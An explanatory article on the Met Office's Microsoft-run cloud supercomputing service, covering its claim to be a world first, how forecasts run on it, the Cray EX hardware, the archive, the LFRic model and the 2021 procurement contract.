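# The Met Office's cloud supercomputing service

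## What did the Met Office announce in November 2026?

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, computes its forecasts on a supercomputer that Microsoft owns, houses, runs and repairs. The Met Office uses the machine over a network under a ten-year contract. UK forecasts have come from this service since May 2025. For sixty years before that, the Met Office produced its daily computer forecasts on equipment in its own buildings.

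In November 2026 the Met Office announced that it had completed its cloud supercomputing transformation and that the service was "now in operational use" (Met Office, 2026). It described the service as the "world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service for weather and climate science".

### The wording of the claim

The phrase is dense, and every qualifier in it shrinks the field in which the Met Office has to be first.

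Weather services have usually bought their own supercomputers, housed them and employed staff to run them. Under a "fully managed" service, the supplier does all of that and the customer pays for an agreed result. *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting*, a Met Office post from spring 2026, contrasts this with the older "build and handover" way of buying. The Met Office seems not to have planned on a fully managed service at first. When the government confirmed up to £1.2 billion for the project in February 2020, the Met Office's *Up to £1.2billion for weather and climate supercomputer* (2020) said the new machine was "to be managed by the Met Office". The agreement with Microsoft came fourteen months later, and in the Met Office's *Supercomputing leap in weather and climate forecasting* the two partners expected to have the machine running by summer 2022. Penny Endersby, the Met Office's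 chief executive, explained the reasoning to Welsch (2025) in *Better forecasts ahead as Met Office transitions to a supercomputer in Azure*, saying that running such a machine "is now a job for specialists".

"Cloud" means computing capacity that customers rent in a supplier's data centres and use over a network. Azure is Microsoft's cloud. The Met Office's part of Azure is in two data centres in the south of England. Their addresses are secret, according to the BBC's *UK weather forecast more accurate with Met Office supercomputer*.

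A supercomputer is many processors joined by a very fast network so that they can work on one calculation together. The weather in one patch of sky depends on the patches around it, so processors that each handle one patch have to keep swapping results. A warehouse of ordinary rented servers can hold just as many processors and still be poor at this. Forecasters have tended to treat supercomputing and cloud computing as separate tools. The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses both. In *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*, Snell (2026) describes their roles as different but complementary.

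In Computer Weekly's *Met Office 'supercomputing as a service' one year old*, Charles Ewen, the Met Office's chief information officer, said the service counts as a supercomputer because of what it is used for. Supercomputing, he said, typically means scientific simulation of the kind needed for forecasts and climate predictions. He considered the service the only supercomputer for science that is truly integrated with a cloud.

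The qualifier "for weather and climate science" leaves out companies and laboratories that rent supercomputing for other purposes, and "in operational use" leaves out trials. Forecasters call a system operational when it runs every day to a timetable and people act on the results. A researcher running the same code on the same machine to test an idea would not count as operational use.

### What was new

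Very little of this was news, since the forecasts had moved to the new supercomputer eighteen months earlier. Welsch writes that about two dozen computer operators and administrators, with a couple of photographers, gathered in a vast hall, where somebody tapped a key and the old machine stopped processing observations. The new one, which had run alongside it for more than a month, took over. The Met Office described the move as "the first phase of the new supercomputer".

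Claims of a world first followed almost at once. In the Met Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*, published in July 2025, Endersby called the service-based model "a world first for this class of scientific supercomputing". The Met Office's *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60*, an anniversary post from the end of that year, described "another world first" and also used the words "fully managed". By spring 2026 the Met Office was celebrating a full year of running a national system "entirely in the cloud". The Science Museum's *Rain in five minutes* was more cautious, describing the system as "thought to be" the first cloud-based supercomputer dedicated to the field.

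The main news in the November 2026 announcement is that the Met Office now considers the transformation complete. The earlier reference to a first phase implied at least one more. In the announcement's headline and summary, the Met Office did not identify a final step or give a date for one.

At least two jobs remained when the Met Office wrote its 2025 annual report. Its weather model already ran routinely on Microsoft's machines, but staff were still adapting the climate model's code to run on them. The other, much larger job was the move to a second set of machines. Microsoft must supply two successive sets during the contract, Generation 1 and Generation 2, and the Met Office expected Generation 2 in 2027. If that date has held, the transformation that ended in 2026 is the move onto Generation 1, and the move to Generation 2 is still to come. Generation 2 is a substantial upgrade, since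 the Met Office said in 2020 that it would look for at least a further threefold increase in capacity from the second half of the programme.

### Who relies on the Met Office

The Met Office was founded in 1854 and has its headquarters in Exeter. It is an executive agency, a part of government with its own management, and a trading fund, funded by what customers pay for its work. Most of those customers are public bodies. According to the Met Office, more than 1,200 customers bring in £330 million a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which sponsors the agency, manages 59% of its funding. Another 18% comes from the defence, foreign and environment ministries, and 13% from the Civil Aviation Authority. The agency employs about 2,480 people at 56 locations, including the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island.

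The public knows the Met Office for its daily forecast and the Shipping Forecast on the BBC, and emergency services know it for the National Severe Weather Warning Service. In January 2025, forecasters issued the first yellow warning for Storm Éowyn six days ahead and raised it to red as the storm came in. Éowyn was the most powerful windstorm to hit the UK in over a decade. The Met Office also supplies forecasts for 35,000 European flights a day. As a specialist centre, it is the only provider of weather and ocean data to the Ministry of Defence, and it is NATO's lead forecaster.

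None of these users can wait for a computer to be repaired. In her interview with Welsch, Endersby compared the 2025 switch to "changing the engines when you're flying over the Atlantic". Her measure of success for that stage was that nobody would notice.

### How a computer forecasts the weather

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores a few numbers for each one, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The computer uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate these values a short time later, typically a few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches tomorrow or next week. Ewen told Welsch that the laws of physics involved are "fairly well understood", but applying them at this scale takes a lot of computing. He said the operational work involves 200 to 300 terabytes of information a day.

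L. F. Richardson tried to calculate a weather forecast by hand in 1917. *From LEO to Azure* (Selwood and Catlow, 2025) reports that the six-hour forecast took six weeks to calculate and was wrong.

Computers removed the six weeks, and forecasters have used the gain to run finer grids. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of columns of air to compute. The time step generally has to halve too, or the calculation becomes unstable, so the work goes up about eightfold. According to the Met Office's anniversary history, its global model had a grid spacing of 90 km in 1991 and 10 km in 2017. By the same rule of thumb, that change requires about 700 times the work (9 × 9 × 9), without adding any layers of atmosphere or improving the treatment of clouds.

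A forecast also has to start from an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. The Met Office receives over 50 billion observations a day from satellites and from instruments on land, at sea and in the air, but they still leave gaps. To fill them, the computer uses a method called data assimilation. It takes a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which has a value for every box, and corrects it with the new observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate at each place. The next forecast starts from the corrected values.

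The estimate is never exact, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors at the start can grow until they spoil the forecast. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or settings, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If nearly all the runs bring heavy rain to Wales on Thursday, a forecaster can predict it with some confidence. If one run in ten produces a violent storm, forecasters need to know that too, even though the storm probably won't come. Ségolène Berthou, who leads a Met Office team working on links between ocean and atmosphere, told Welsch that this variety can help to catch extreme weather more days in advance. But each run takes as much computer time as a separate forecast, so a larger ensemble leaves less computer time for a finer grid.

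The usual unit for the speed of such machines is the petaflop, a thousand million million calculations per second. Suppliers quote a theoretical peak, and real weather models run well below it. Microsoft's service for the Met Office has around 1.8 million processor cores and, as Computer Weekly reported, a peak of about 60 petaflops. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need nearly three months to match one second of the machine's theoretical peak.

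### Sixty years of machines

In the early 1950s, Met Office researchers Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds ran experimental forecasts on other organisations' computers. They used EDSAC at Cambridge and, in the evenings, LEO, which the firm of Lyons had designed for commercial work. Selwood and Catlow give the grid as 18 points by 14. A 24-hour forecast took four hours to compute, and the resulting chart looked right.

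The Met Office's first computer of its own was a Ferranti Mercury, nicknamed "Meteor", at Dunstable in 1959, which it used for research. It produced its first operational computer forecast on 2 November 1965, using an English Electric KDF9 called "Comet" at Bracknell, and made a media event of it. The forecast model covered only a region of the globe, with two layers of atmosphere and grid points 300 km apart.

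An IBM 360/195 followed in 1971, and soon afterwards a ten-level model that could predict rain from weather fronts. A Cyber 205 arrived in 1982, along with the first Met Office model to cover the whole globe, which Selwood and Catlow attribute to the Falklands War. The next machine, the ETA-10 of 1989, had processors cooled with liquid nitrogen. Its maker, ETA Systems, closed before the Met Office had formally accepted it. In the 1990s the Met Office used supercomputers from Cray, an American manufacturer, one of which ranked third in the world. The Unified Model, the physics-based model that the Met Office uses for both weather and climate, was introduced in 1991. When the organisation moved from Bracknell to Exeter in the early 2000s, it relocated its supercomputers without missing a forecast. Machines from NEC and IBM came next, followed by more from Cray.

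Microsoft's service replaced that last Cray, the XC40, which consisted of three machines. According to the Met Office's *Our supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting*, an identical pair ran the time-critical forecasts, so that each could cover for the other, and a larger third machine served research. Together they had 460,000 cores and a peak of 16 petaflops. The 2015 handover to the XC40 was much like the one in 2025. The Register's *A 16 Petaflop Cray* (2015) reports that engineers moved thirty applications, the largest of them two million lines of Fortran, and planned to run the old IBM and the new Cray side by side for a few months before relying on the Cray alone.

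The BBC reported that the XC40's successor can do more than four times as many calculations per second. The Met Office's own figure of six times refers to capacity, meaning how much forecasting work the system can get through.

Endersby introduced the Azure service in 2025 as the Met Office's 14th generation of supercomputer, though she prefaced the number with "I think". The count depends on what qualifies. Computer Weekly calls the service the 14th iteration but, in the same article, calls the XC40 the Met Office's fourth supercomputer. Selwood and Catlow, who both work at the Met Office, highlight that operational forecasts now run outside its own data centre for the first time. The design has also changed to four separate systems across the two sites.

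### Main events, 2020 to 2026

- 17 February 2020: The government confirms up to £1.2 billion for a new weather and climate supercomputer.
- 22 April 2021: The Met Office and Microsoft announce their agreement.
- Summer 2022: The planned start passes, with forecasts still running on the Cray machines.
- December 2024: Met Office scientists begin to test and use Microsoft's machines.
- May 2025: Operational forecasts move to the new service after more than a month of parallel running.
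- July 2025: The Met Office tells Parliament, in its annual report, that the service model is a world first.
- February 2026: The Met Office launches its most significant scientific upgrade in more than three years.
- Spring 2026: The Met Office marks its first full year of forecasting in the cloud.
- November 2026: The Met Office announces that its cloud supercomputing transformation is complete.

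## How does a weather forecast run on the service?

The Met Office starts a new global forecast four times a day. The one that starts from midnight UTC (the same as clock time in Britain in winter) usually reaches customers between 04:30 and 04:50 UTC, according to the Met Office's *Atmospheric model run availability*. The Met Office spends about half of that delay waiting for observations, and the supercomputer needs only about an hour and a half.

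### Waiting for observations

The Met Office collects observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys, weather balloons and land stations in a database, and some take hours to arrive. Starting a forecast later would include more of them but leave less time to compute. According to *Data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (Thomas, 2025), the Met Office compromises by using whatever has arrived 2 hours and 20 minutes after a global forecast's starting time, so the midnight run begins at about 02:20. That run uses observations from a six-hour window centred on midnight, so the cut-off comes before the window closes at 03:00. A later update cycle can use observations that miss the cut-off.

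Thomas, who works at the Met Office, counts about 385 million observations a day. Publicity for the new service gives 50 billion, more than a hundred times as many, and an older Met Office page about the Cray machines gives 215 billion. These can't all be counts of the same thing. None of the three sources defines an observation, but one satellite instrument may measure many wavelengths at each point, so a count of raw readings would be far higher than a count of reports.

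Thomas estimates that the forecast uses roughly 5% of the observations. Software rejects readings that are physically impossible, ship reports that give a position on land, and values too far from what the last six-hour forecast predicted for that spot. But most of the discarded data is good, and is removed deliberately because neighbouring satellite readings tend to be wrong in the same direction. A system that treats their errors as independent will give the readings too much weight. In a trial Thomas describes, researchers used about 8,000 wind measurements from UK radars per cycle instead of 2,000. The results fitted the observations much worse when the researchers treated the errors as independent, but the fit improved when they allowed for the similarity between neighbouring errors, and the calculation took hardly any longer.

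Satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations kept for the forecast. The rest come from instruments that measure the air directly. These account for about 20% of the observations' total effect on the forecast, because they help correct biases in the satellite data.

### The supercomputer's 85 minutes

A forecast begins with data assimilation. The Met Office's method, 4D-Var, searches for a starting state that fits both the earlier forecast and the observations as closely as possible, with each observation compared at the time it was made. Every disagreement adds a penalty, which is heavier where the information is more reliable. The computer repeatedly adjusts the starting state to reduce the total penalty. 4D-Var uses the spread among 44 ensemble forecasts to estimate where the earlier forecast is likely to be wrong, according to the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models*.

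Thomas gives the size and length of each job. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and each node has its own processors and memory.

| Job | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the observations | 135 | 5 to 6 min |
| Atmospheric assimilation, stage 1 | 48 | 5 min 42 s |
| Atmospheric assimilation, stage 2 | 128 | 15 min 56 s |
| Ocean assimilation | 11 | 16 min 5 s |
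| Seven-day forecast, atmosphere and ocean | 414 | 58 min 13 s |

If the ocean assimilation runs alongside the atmospheric one, the chain takes about 85 minutes, so a run that starts at 02:20 finishes at about 03:45. That leaves at least 45 minutes to turn the output into products. The schedule seems to have some slack, as the Met Office's *Atmospheric Models Service Status* shows the midnight run of 7 March 2026 arriving at 04:14, a quarter of an hour early. Thomas presented his timings three weeks after the switch to Microsoft's machines and did not say which machine they came from, so they may have been measured on the Cray.

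The forecast is by far the biggest job in the table. The global model divides the atmosphere into 2,560 × 1,920 columns, about 10 km apart at middle latitudes, with 70 levels in each, which makes 344 million boxes. Each step advances the forecast by four minutes, so seven days take 2,520 steps, and the machine has to complete one every 1.4 seconds to finish in 58 minutes. The midnight and noon runs cover the full seven days, while the 06:00 and 18:00 runs stop at 67 hours.

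### The UK model and the ensembles

The Met Office releases its midnight UK forecast before the midnight global forecast has started running. It waits only 45 minutes for observations for the UK run, and customers can get the results between 01:40 and 02:10. The UK model covers a limited region, so it needs values for the air that blows in across its edges. Those values have to come from an earlier global run because the midnight one is not yet available.

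The UK model has 1.5 km boxes over the UK and Ireland and 4 km boxes further out, and it advances one minute at a time. It has only about 68 million boxes, but it takes four steps for every one the global model takes. Simulating a day of UK weather therefore needs about four fifths as many box updates as simulating a day of global weather. The Met Office runs the model every hour. Sixteen of the 24 daily runs cover the next 12 hours, six cover 54 hours, and two cover five days.

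The global ensemble arrives last, between 06:25 and 06:55. In the set-up that the Met Office introduced in 2022, it consists of 18 runs on a 20 km grid with five-minute steps. Each run has a quarter of the columns and four fifths of the steps of the 10 km forecast, so it needs about a fifth of the computation, and the 18 together need 3.6 times as much as the 10 km forecast. In January 2026 the Met Office extended these runs from seven days to ten, as its *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* explains. The extension adds 43% to the ensemble's computation.

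Forecasters reuse old members to get a larger ensemble without more computing. They combine each global set with the one from six hours earlier, which gives 36 members. The UK ensemble, on a 2.2 km grid, adds only three new members an hour, so forecasters pool the last six hours to get 18. The older members started from less recent information, so 18 pooled members are somewhat less useful than 18 new ones.

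### From numbers to a forecast

The models produce a very large set of numbers on their own grids and levels. A program called the Standard Gridding Engine converts these to the heights, pressures and file formats that customers use. Other software corrects known systematic errors in the models, such as those in wind speed and visibility. The Met Office then blends its detailed models with the ensembles to produce the forecasts on its website and app.

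The blend expresses the result as probabilities. A single shower could give a whole day a 100% chance of rain, which would be correct but useless. According to the Met Office's *Changes & Updates*, the new daily summaries for days 8 to 14 instead start from the fraction of the day likely to be wet, calculated in three-hour blocks. The Met Office scheduled the new suite for 21 January 2026, the month before it publicised the upgrade. It warned customers that heavier processing would delay the global data by 10 to 20 minutes, but said the 06:00 blend would come out at about 07:00 instead of 11:00.

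Delivery involves Amazon's cloud business as well as Microsoft. The Met Office's *Cloud collaboration powering real-time weather intelligence* lists both as partners in real-time services. The Met Office also shares two years of global model output for free through Amazon's cloud.

### Why the distance from Exeter matters so little

Wind and pressure link each box of air to the next, so the model needs recent values from a box's neighbours to advance it to the next step. On 414 nodes, each node computes about 12,000 columns, a patch roughly 109 columns across. A node already has the neighbours' values in memory for columns inside its patch, but columns on the edge have neighbours on other nodes. Each node therefore stores a copy of a strip of those neighbouring columns, called a "halo", and has to keep refreshing it.

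The processors have to refresh their halos more than once per step because pressure changes spread so fast that the model must find new values for the whole globe together, which it does by making an estimate and improving it repeatedly. The Unified Model's successor, which keeps the same general approach to stepping through time, solves this global problem four times in every step, according to *Design Aspects of the Met Office Dynamical Core* (Bendall, 2025). Bull, Coughtrie and colleagues measured the time spent on communication in *Performance and scaling of the LFRic weather and climate model*. Besides refreshing the halos, the processors have to form sums over the entire globe, and none can continue until the slowest has contributed.

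Suppose each step needs 1,000 exchanges, one after another. A seven-day forecast then needs 2.5 million. If each exchange takes two millionths of a second, a realistic figure for a supercomputer's internal network, they add five seconds to the forecast. If each had to travel through 300 km of optical fibre, which takes light about 1.5 thousandths of a second, they would add 63 minutes and the forecast would take twice as long.

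The link to Exeter is outside this loop. Staff send an instruction to start and the results come back when they are ready, so a delay of a few thousandths of a second happens a handful of times instead of millions. The Met Office and Microsoft told Computer Weekly that the delay is comparable with the one between the headquarters and the old machines. Splitting a forecast between machines or sites would add delays millions of times, which is a good reason to keep each forecast inside one machine at one site.

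The amount of data is a bigger problem for a long-distance link than the delay. Charles Ewen of the Met Office mentioned a figure of 200 to 300 terabytes a day. Sending all of that to Exeter would take a line running at 19 to 28 gigabits per second around the clock. It makes more sense to store and process the output close to the machines and send out only what people need.

A forecast with a deadline needs to take the same time every day, but even a fast network can be unreliable if other jobs congest it. Carpenter (2021), in a presentation for the manufacturer HPE, reported a test in which engineers ran the Unified Model on an old Cray XC40 and a newer Cray EX while another program flooded each network with small messages. Congestion showed up clearly on the XC40 but did not interfere with the model on the EX. The EX's network, Slingshot, slows down the sources of congestion and leaves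 other traffic alone. Because this was a vendor's demonstration on machines of different sizes, it is better evidence of what Slingshot is designed to do than of how the Met Office's forecasts perform.

### What is in the data centres

The forecasts run on four HPE Cray EX supercomputers, called quadrants, with two at each site. HPE, an American manufacturer, now owns Cray, so the Met Office moved to another generation of the same family of machines. In HPCwire's *Behind the Met Office's Procurement of a Billion-Dollar Microsoft System* (2021), Richard Lawrence, the Met Office's supercomputing specialist, explained that having four machines lets staff update one or move work off a faulty one while losing less of the total capacity than they would with fewer machines.

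Only part of the service is cloud computing in the everyday sense. The quadrants are dedicated machines that Microsoft has connected to Azure, and around them are services like those it rents to other customers. *Met Office HPC and Cloud Convergence* (Lawrence, 2021) describes a "cloud native" set of clusters for work that spends more time reading and writing data than calculating. These clusters belong to Azure's HB series and have their own fast internal networks.

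| Part | Equipment | Dedicated or ordinary cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and climate simulations | Four HPE Cray EX quadrants with AMD processors | Dedicated |
| Data-heavy analysis | Azure HB-series clusters | Ordinary cloud |
| Archive | Storage system built in Azure | Cloud, set up for the Met Office |
| Delivery to users | Services from Amazon and Microsoft | Ordinary cloud |

Lawrence ended his 2021 slides with the line, "cloud is forecast… but quite how cloudy remains unclear". The part of the service that computes tomorrow's weather is not very cloud-like. A customer with an ordinary Azure account could rent something like the HB clusters today, but not a quadrant.

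In 2021 Gayle Sheppard, a Microsoft vice president, announced "over 1.5 million" processor cores, and by 2026 the figure was around 1.8 million. The two figures are compatible, but the extra 300,000 could also have been added later, as Sheppard said that Microsoft would start with third-generation AMD EPYC processors and later "augment" them with the next generation. Oddly, the peak speed stayed at about 60 petaflops, which works out at 40 billion calculations per second for each core in 2021 and 33 billion in 2026. Perhaps the peak is a figure from the original design that nobody updated, or perhaps the later count of cores includes some of the Azure clusters. Microsoft and the Met Office have given only totals, which aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

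By either count, one forecast uses very little of the system. Bull and colleagues ran their tests on research machines of the same type, Cray EX, with 128 cores per node. If the Met Office's nodes are similar, the 414 in Thomas's table contain about 53,000 cores, or 3% of the system's 1.8 million. The rest are available for the ensembles, the UK model, climate simulations and researchers' experiments, and as backup in a breakdown.

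### The archive

The old Cray system had 24 petabytes of storage, which 250 terabytes a day would fill in about three months. Data kept for longer has to go into an archive, which is large because researchers need old forecasts and observations to test new models. Under the Microsoft contract, the archive also moves to Azure. DatacenterDynamics reports that Tape Ark, an Australian company, won the subcontract to transfer more than 220 petabytes from tape, which Tape Ark believes is the largest such job in the world.

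According to Lawrence, the archive should hold about 1.5 exabytes by 2027 and 4 by 2032. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, so the 2032 figure is about 18 times what was on the tapes. Between those two dates, the archive would grow by 1.4 petabytes a day. HPCwire's forecast fits this fairly well. It starts from 200 terabytes a day in 2021, which increases fivefold with Generation 1, to one petabyte now, and another two and a half times with Generation 2, to 2.5 petabytes. Ewen's figure of 200 to 300 terabytes, from the month of the switch, is still close to the old level. Either the growth had not yet happened, or he was counting only the daily forecasts and leaving out research.

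Lawrence's team wanted an "active" archive, which scientists can search and read quickly, and kept the old archive's commands. Scientists can analyse data on the Azure clusters without first copying it to Exeter. Keeping the data on Azure also ties it to the supplier, since several exabytes would be very slow to move elsewhere.

Writing output can also delay a forecast. In a test by Bull and colleagues on the old XC40, a coarse version of the new model wrote about 400 gigabytes over two simulated days. The processors waited 15 minutes for room in the queue to the disks. Arranging the output servers in two tiers cut the wait to 0.7 minutes.

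### What six times the capacity buys

The contract promised six times the capacity of the Cray machines, but this makes the grid much less than six times finer.

The usual rule is that the time step shrinks along with the grid spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies the work by eight. In general, the work grows with the cube of the factor by which the spacing shrinks. Six times the Cray's capacity therefore allows a factor of 1.82, the cube root of 6, which would reduce a 10 km grid to 5.5 km. When Generation 2 triples the capacity again, to 18 times the Cray's, the same calculation gives 3.8 km. These figures assume that the Met Office uses all the extra capacity for a finer grid, and none for extra levels, extra ensemble members or better treatment of clouds.

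The rule slightly overstates the computation needed for the Met Office's model, whose method tolerates long time steps. The ensemble takes five-minute steps at 20 km and the detailed forecast takes four-minute steps at 10 km, so halving the spacing takes five times as much computation, not eight. If that ratio held on finer grids, six times the capacity would allow a spacing of about 4.6 km.

A 5.5 km forecast still has to finish within the same hour, but it has 1.8 times as many steps. Each step therefore has to finish in about three quarters of a second, with more than three times as many columns in it, which is only possible if the forecast is spread over many more nodes. Extra ensemble members are much easier to accommodate, because each can run on its own nodes without exchanging data with the others. The Met Office's January 2026 upgrade is consistent with this: it left the global grid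 at 10 km and made the ensemble forecasts longer.

### Four times as fast, or six?

The new service has a peak of about 60 petaflops. The Register gave the old Cray's peak as 16 petaflops, which makes the new peak 3.75 times as high. The Met Office's own page about the Cray gives "more than 14,000 trillion" operations a second, or 14 petaflops, which raises the ratio to about 4.3. That agrees with the "more than four times faster" in Digital Watch's *Met Office and Microsoft debut AI-ready forecasting system*.

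Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Peak speed is what the processors could do if they never had to wait for data. When running weather models, they often wait for memory or for other processors, so a machine with better memory and a better network does more forecasting per petaflop. To do six times the work with 3.75 times the peak speed, the new machines need to do 60% more forecasting per petaflop than the Cray did, or 40% more if the 14-petaflop figure is used. Improvements of that size are plausible between machines several years apart.

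The Met Office measures supercomputer capacity "not through petaflops, but through our weather forecast workloads," Lawrence told the meeting that HPCwire covered. It set those workloads as benchmarks in the procurement and asked for six times the volume. This is a better target than petaflops, which are of little use to people outside computing, but outsiders can't check it. Lawrence did not list the workloads or how much each one counts, and the public accounts of the contract repeat the sixfold figure without a measured result. Some also confuse workload volume with petaflops. HPCwire, for example, describes the 60 petaflops as "totaling a sixfold increase" in computing power.

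### LFRic

The Unified Model is poorly suited to ever larger machines because of the shape of its grid. Its columns sit where lines of latitude and longitude cross, so they crowd together near the poles, where the lines of longitude meet. For a grid with 10 km north-south spacing, Bendall gives an east-west spacing of 12 metres beside the pole. A wind of 50 metres per second crosses 1,000 grid boxes of that width in one four-minute step. To predict the air in a box, the model traces it back to where it was one step earlier, and near the poles the data for that place may be in a distant processor's memory. Finer grids make this much worse. At 1 km spacing, the boxes beside the pole would be 10 cm wide, according to the Met Office's *LFRic*.

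Bull and colleagues tested the Unified Model on the XC40, with a grid of about 6.5 km and up to 73,728 cores. As they added nodes, data traffic around the poles stopped the model from speeding up as much as it should have. This problem appeared on a grid coarser than the 5.5 km grid calculated above, which the new capacity could in principle support.

The Met Office and its partners began work on a replacement in 2011. Adams, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *LFRic*, presented the result as preparation for exascale computing, which means machines of 1,000 petaflops or more. That threshold is about 17 times the peak of Generation 1. The name LFRic comes from L. F. Richardson, who imagined thousands of human calculators each working on a part of the globe.

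LFRic replaces the grid of latitude and longitude with a cubed sphere, which is like a rubber cube with a square grid on each face, inflated until it is round. The version with 10 km spacing has 896 × 896 columns on each of the six faces, or 4.8 million in total. That is almost as many as now, but they are spread fairly evenly instead of bunching together at the poles. The new grid needs a different numerical method, which also exactly tracks the mass of air and moisture entering and leaving each box. Bendall notes that this was the top request from users of the Unified Model. Much else is deliberately unchanged, including most of the treatment of clouds, rain and radiation.

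The other big change is how people write the code. In LFRic, scientists write the equations, and a program named PSyclone generates the instructions that divide the work among processors and move data between them. If the next supercomputer has a different kind of processor, engineers should be able to change what PSyclone produces without rewriting the scientists' code. The Met Office expects future machines to mix several types of processor, including the graphics chips that run AI weather models, so it could need this flexibility as early as Generation 2.

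Tests so far are encouraging. Bull and colleagues found that the core of the new model, which solves the equations of motion, kept speeding up well on up to 768 nodes of Cray EX machines in Edinburgh and Perth, Australia. They used 120 levels and a somewhat finer grid than today's, but switched off the writing of output, which made the speedup look better than it would with output on. Bendall reported in 2025 that the new model's global forecasts were close in quality to the Unified Model's and at least as stable. However, data assimilation still ran on the old grid, and matching the Unified Model over the UK was a goal for that year.

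In 2019 NeSI, a New Zealand research computing body whose staff contribute to the code, expected LFRic to take over in 2025, but the Met Office now aims to have the new operational systems ready for its next supercomputer, Generation 2, by 2027/28. A few parts of the new systems are already in daily use. Since January 2026 the global forecast has used the new programme's software to process its observations, and the UK model is due to follow in the next upgrade. The Unified Model still produces the forecast itself.

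## Why did the Met Office hire computing instead of buying a machine, and why did it start late?

Until the Microsoft contract, the Met Office replaced its supercomputer about every five years, when newer technology had made it obsolete. It bought the archive and a cluster for data-heavy analysis in separate purchases, and kept everything on its own site, as Lawrence explained in 2021.

Buying a supercomputer takes so long that staff had hardly finished one purchase before they started another. The programme that led to the Microsoft contract began in January 2018, according to project data from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS, 2021), which sponsored the Met Office until 2023. The Cray XC40 had taken over the forecasts less than three years earlier, and its replacement took over more than seven years after the programme began.

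### Four reasons to change

Lawrence gave four reasons for hiring computing instead of buying a machine: the power supply to the site, ageing mechanical and electrical plant, a "procurement conveyor belt", and a wish to stop running infrastructure.

A supercomputer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a much more powerful machine usually needs a bigger power supply and more cooling. Installing six times the capacity in Exeter would probably have meant rebuilding much of what surrounded the computer. Jeremy Brittenden, a lawyer who worked on the deal for the Met Office, said that anyone who wants maximum efficiency now has to consider the cooling and how the parts fit together, as well as the chip (quoted in Jarvis, 2021, in the trade magazine *Partnerships Bulletin*).

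Those are good reasons to leave the Exeter data halls, but not to give up owning the computer, because the Met Office could have bought a machine and rented space for it in somebody else's data centre. The case for a managed service rests more on the other two reasons. A ten-year contract with a replacement halfway through needs one competition instead of the old cycle's two, and this contract also covered the archive and the analysis cluster. "It was not just buying a supercomputer," Mark Hunt, an associate director of the programme, told Jarvis. On running infrastructure, Penny Endersby, the chief executive, told Welsch that the Met Office's core business is helping people make better decisions through its forecasts.

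Cloud computing was not among the four reasons. Lawrence described the Met Office as open to various ways of delivering the service. Early on, it considered putting some of the equipment abroad, where greener electricity was easier to find. Defence and regulated aviation depend on the daily forecasts, so only research work could realistically have gone overseas.

By 2025 the Met Office was giving different reasons. Charles Ewen, its chief information officer, told Welsch that with Azure it could add capacity for a research project without building anything, and could decide later how to combine machine learning with its existing supercomputing. Those may be real advantages, but Ewen described them after Microsoft had won, so Lawrence's list probably better explains why the Met Office originally wanted a managed service.

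### What the contract covers

The two sides concluded the contract on 9 April 2021, according to the official award notice, the Met Office's *Supercomputing 2020+* (2021). It covers ten years, from 2022 to 2032, and the Met Office can extend it by up to two more if it gets the approvals and the money. BEIS, in *Met Office Supercomputing 2020+ Programme* (2023), lists what Microsoft must supply:

- Generation 1, with six times the capacity of the Cray machines
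- Generation 2, with a target of three times the capacity of Generation 1
- data centre space, with power, cooling, networking and security
- more storage, and more computing for scientific analysis
- support around the clock for the whole term

The Met Office pays for a computing service when it is available, instead of buying equipment. Governments have used this arrangement for roads and hospitals that private companies build and run. A supplier that delivers late or lets the service fail should be paid late or lose some of the money. BEIS describes the contract as "fixed price, fixed outcome", with Microsoft accepting the risk of general economic changes.

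Generation 2 is harder to fit into such a contract because in 2021 nobody knew which processors would be on sale in 2027 or what they would cost. Brittenden told Jarvis that one of the hardest tasks was to ensure value for money from a complete replacement when the technology was changing so quickly. With a fixed price, Microsoft bears the loss if chips cost more than it expected. If chips become much cheaper, the Met Office may get less for its money than it would have from a new competition in 2026. BEIS also words the promise for Generation 2 more loosely, as capacity "targeted at" three times that of Generation 1.

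The tender documents divided Generation 1 into two parts, 1a and 1b. This split may explain why the Met Office called the machines it began using in 2025 a "first phase". It also makes it more likely that the increase from 1.5 million to 1.8 million processor cores was planned.

BEIS compared several sizes of contract before it asked for final bids. The last column of this table multiplies the two increases.

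| BEIS's name for the option | Length | Increases in capacity | Final capacity (Cray = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Minimum | 5 years | None (like-for-like replacement) | 1 |
| Do-Minimum-Commitment (chosen) | 10 years | 6 times, then 3 times | 18 |
| Do-Likely-Requirement | 10 years | 6 times, then 4 times | 24 |
| Do-More | 10 years | 6 times, then 8 times | 48 |

BEIS and the Met Office chose the smallest of the ten-year options, which was smaller than the one named as the likely requirement. According to BEIS, it provided the minimum capability the Met Office needed for its strategy and kept the investment to a level that suited the likely competition among suppliers.

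The Met Office still has to expand its network of weather instruments and adapt its own systems to the much larger volume of model output.

### The competition

The Met Office consulted possible suppliers twice before it invited bids. It delayed the competition partly because the market was changing so fast, and partly to test whether enough companies would want such an unusual contract. Government approval was also slow. Alison Wilson, of the Met Office's commercial team, told Jarvis that changes in government often brought in new decision-makers, and staff had to explain again why they were abandoning the usual method.

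The competition opened in February 2020, just before the pandemic reached Britain in force. It was a competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses its needs with bidders over several rounds before they make final offers. Staff held four rounds remotely in less than a year. The process took 14 months, which the team believed was a record for such a complex deal. They were in a hurry because the new machine had to be ready before the old one ran "out of steam", as Jarvis put it.

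The award notice records three tenders, but only two bidders made a final offer. They were Microsoft, with machines from HPE, and Atos, a French technology company that builds supercomputers. Quality counted for 60% of the marks, cost for 30% and legal terms for 10%.

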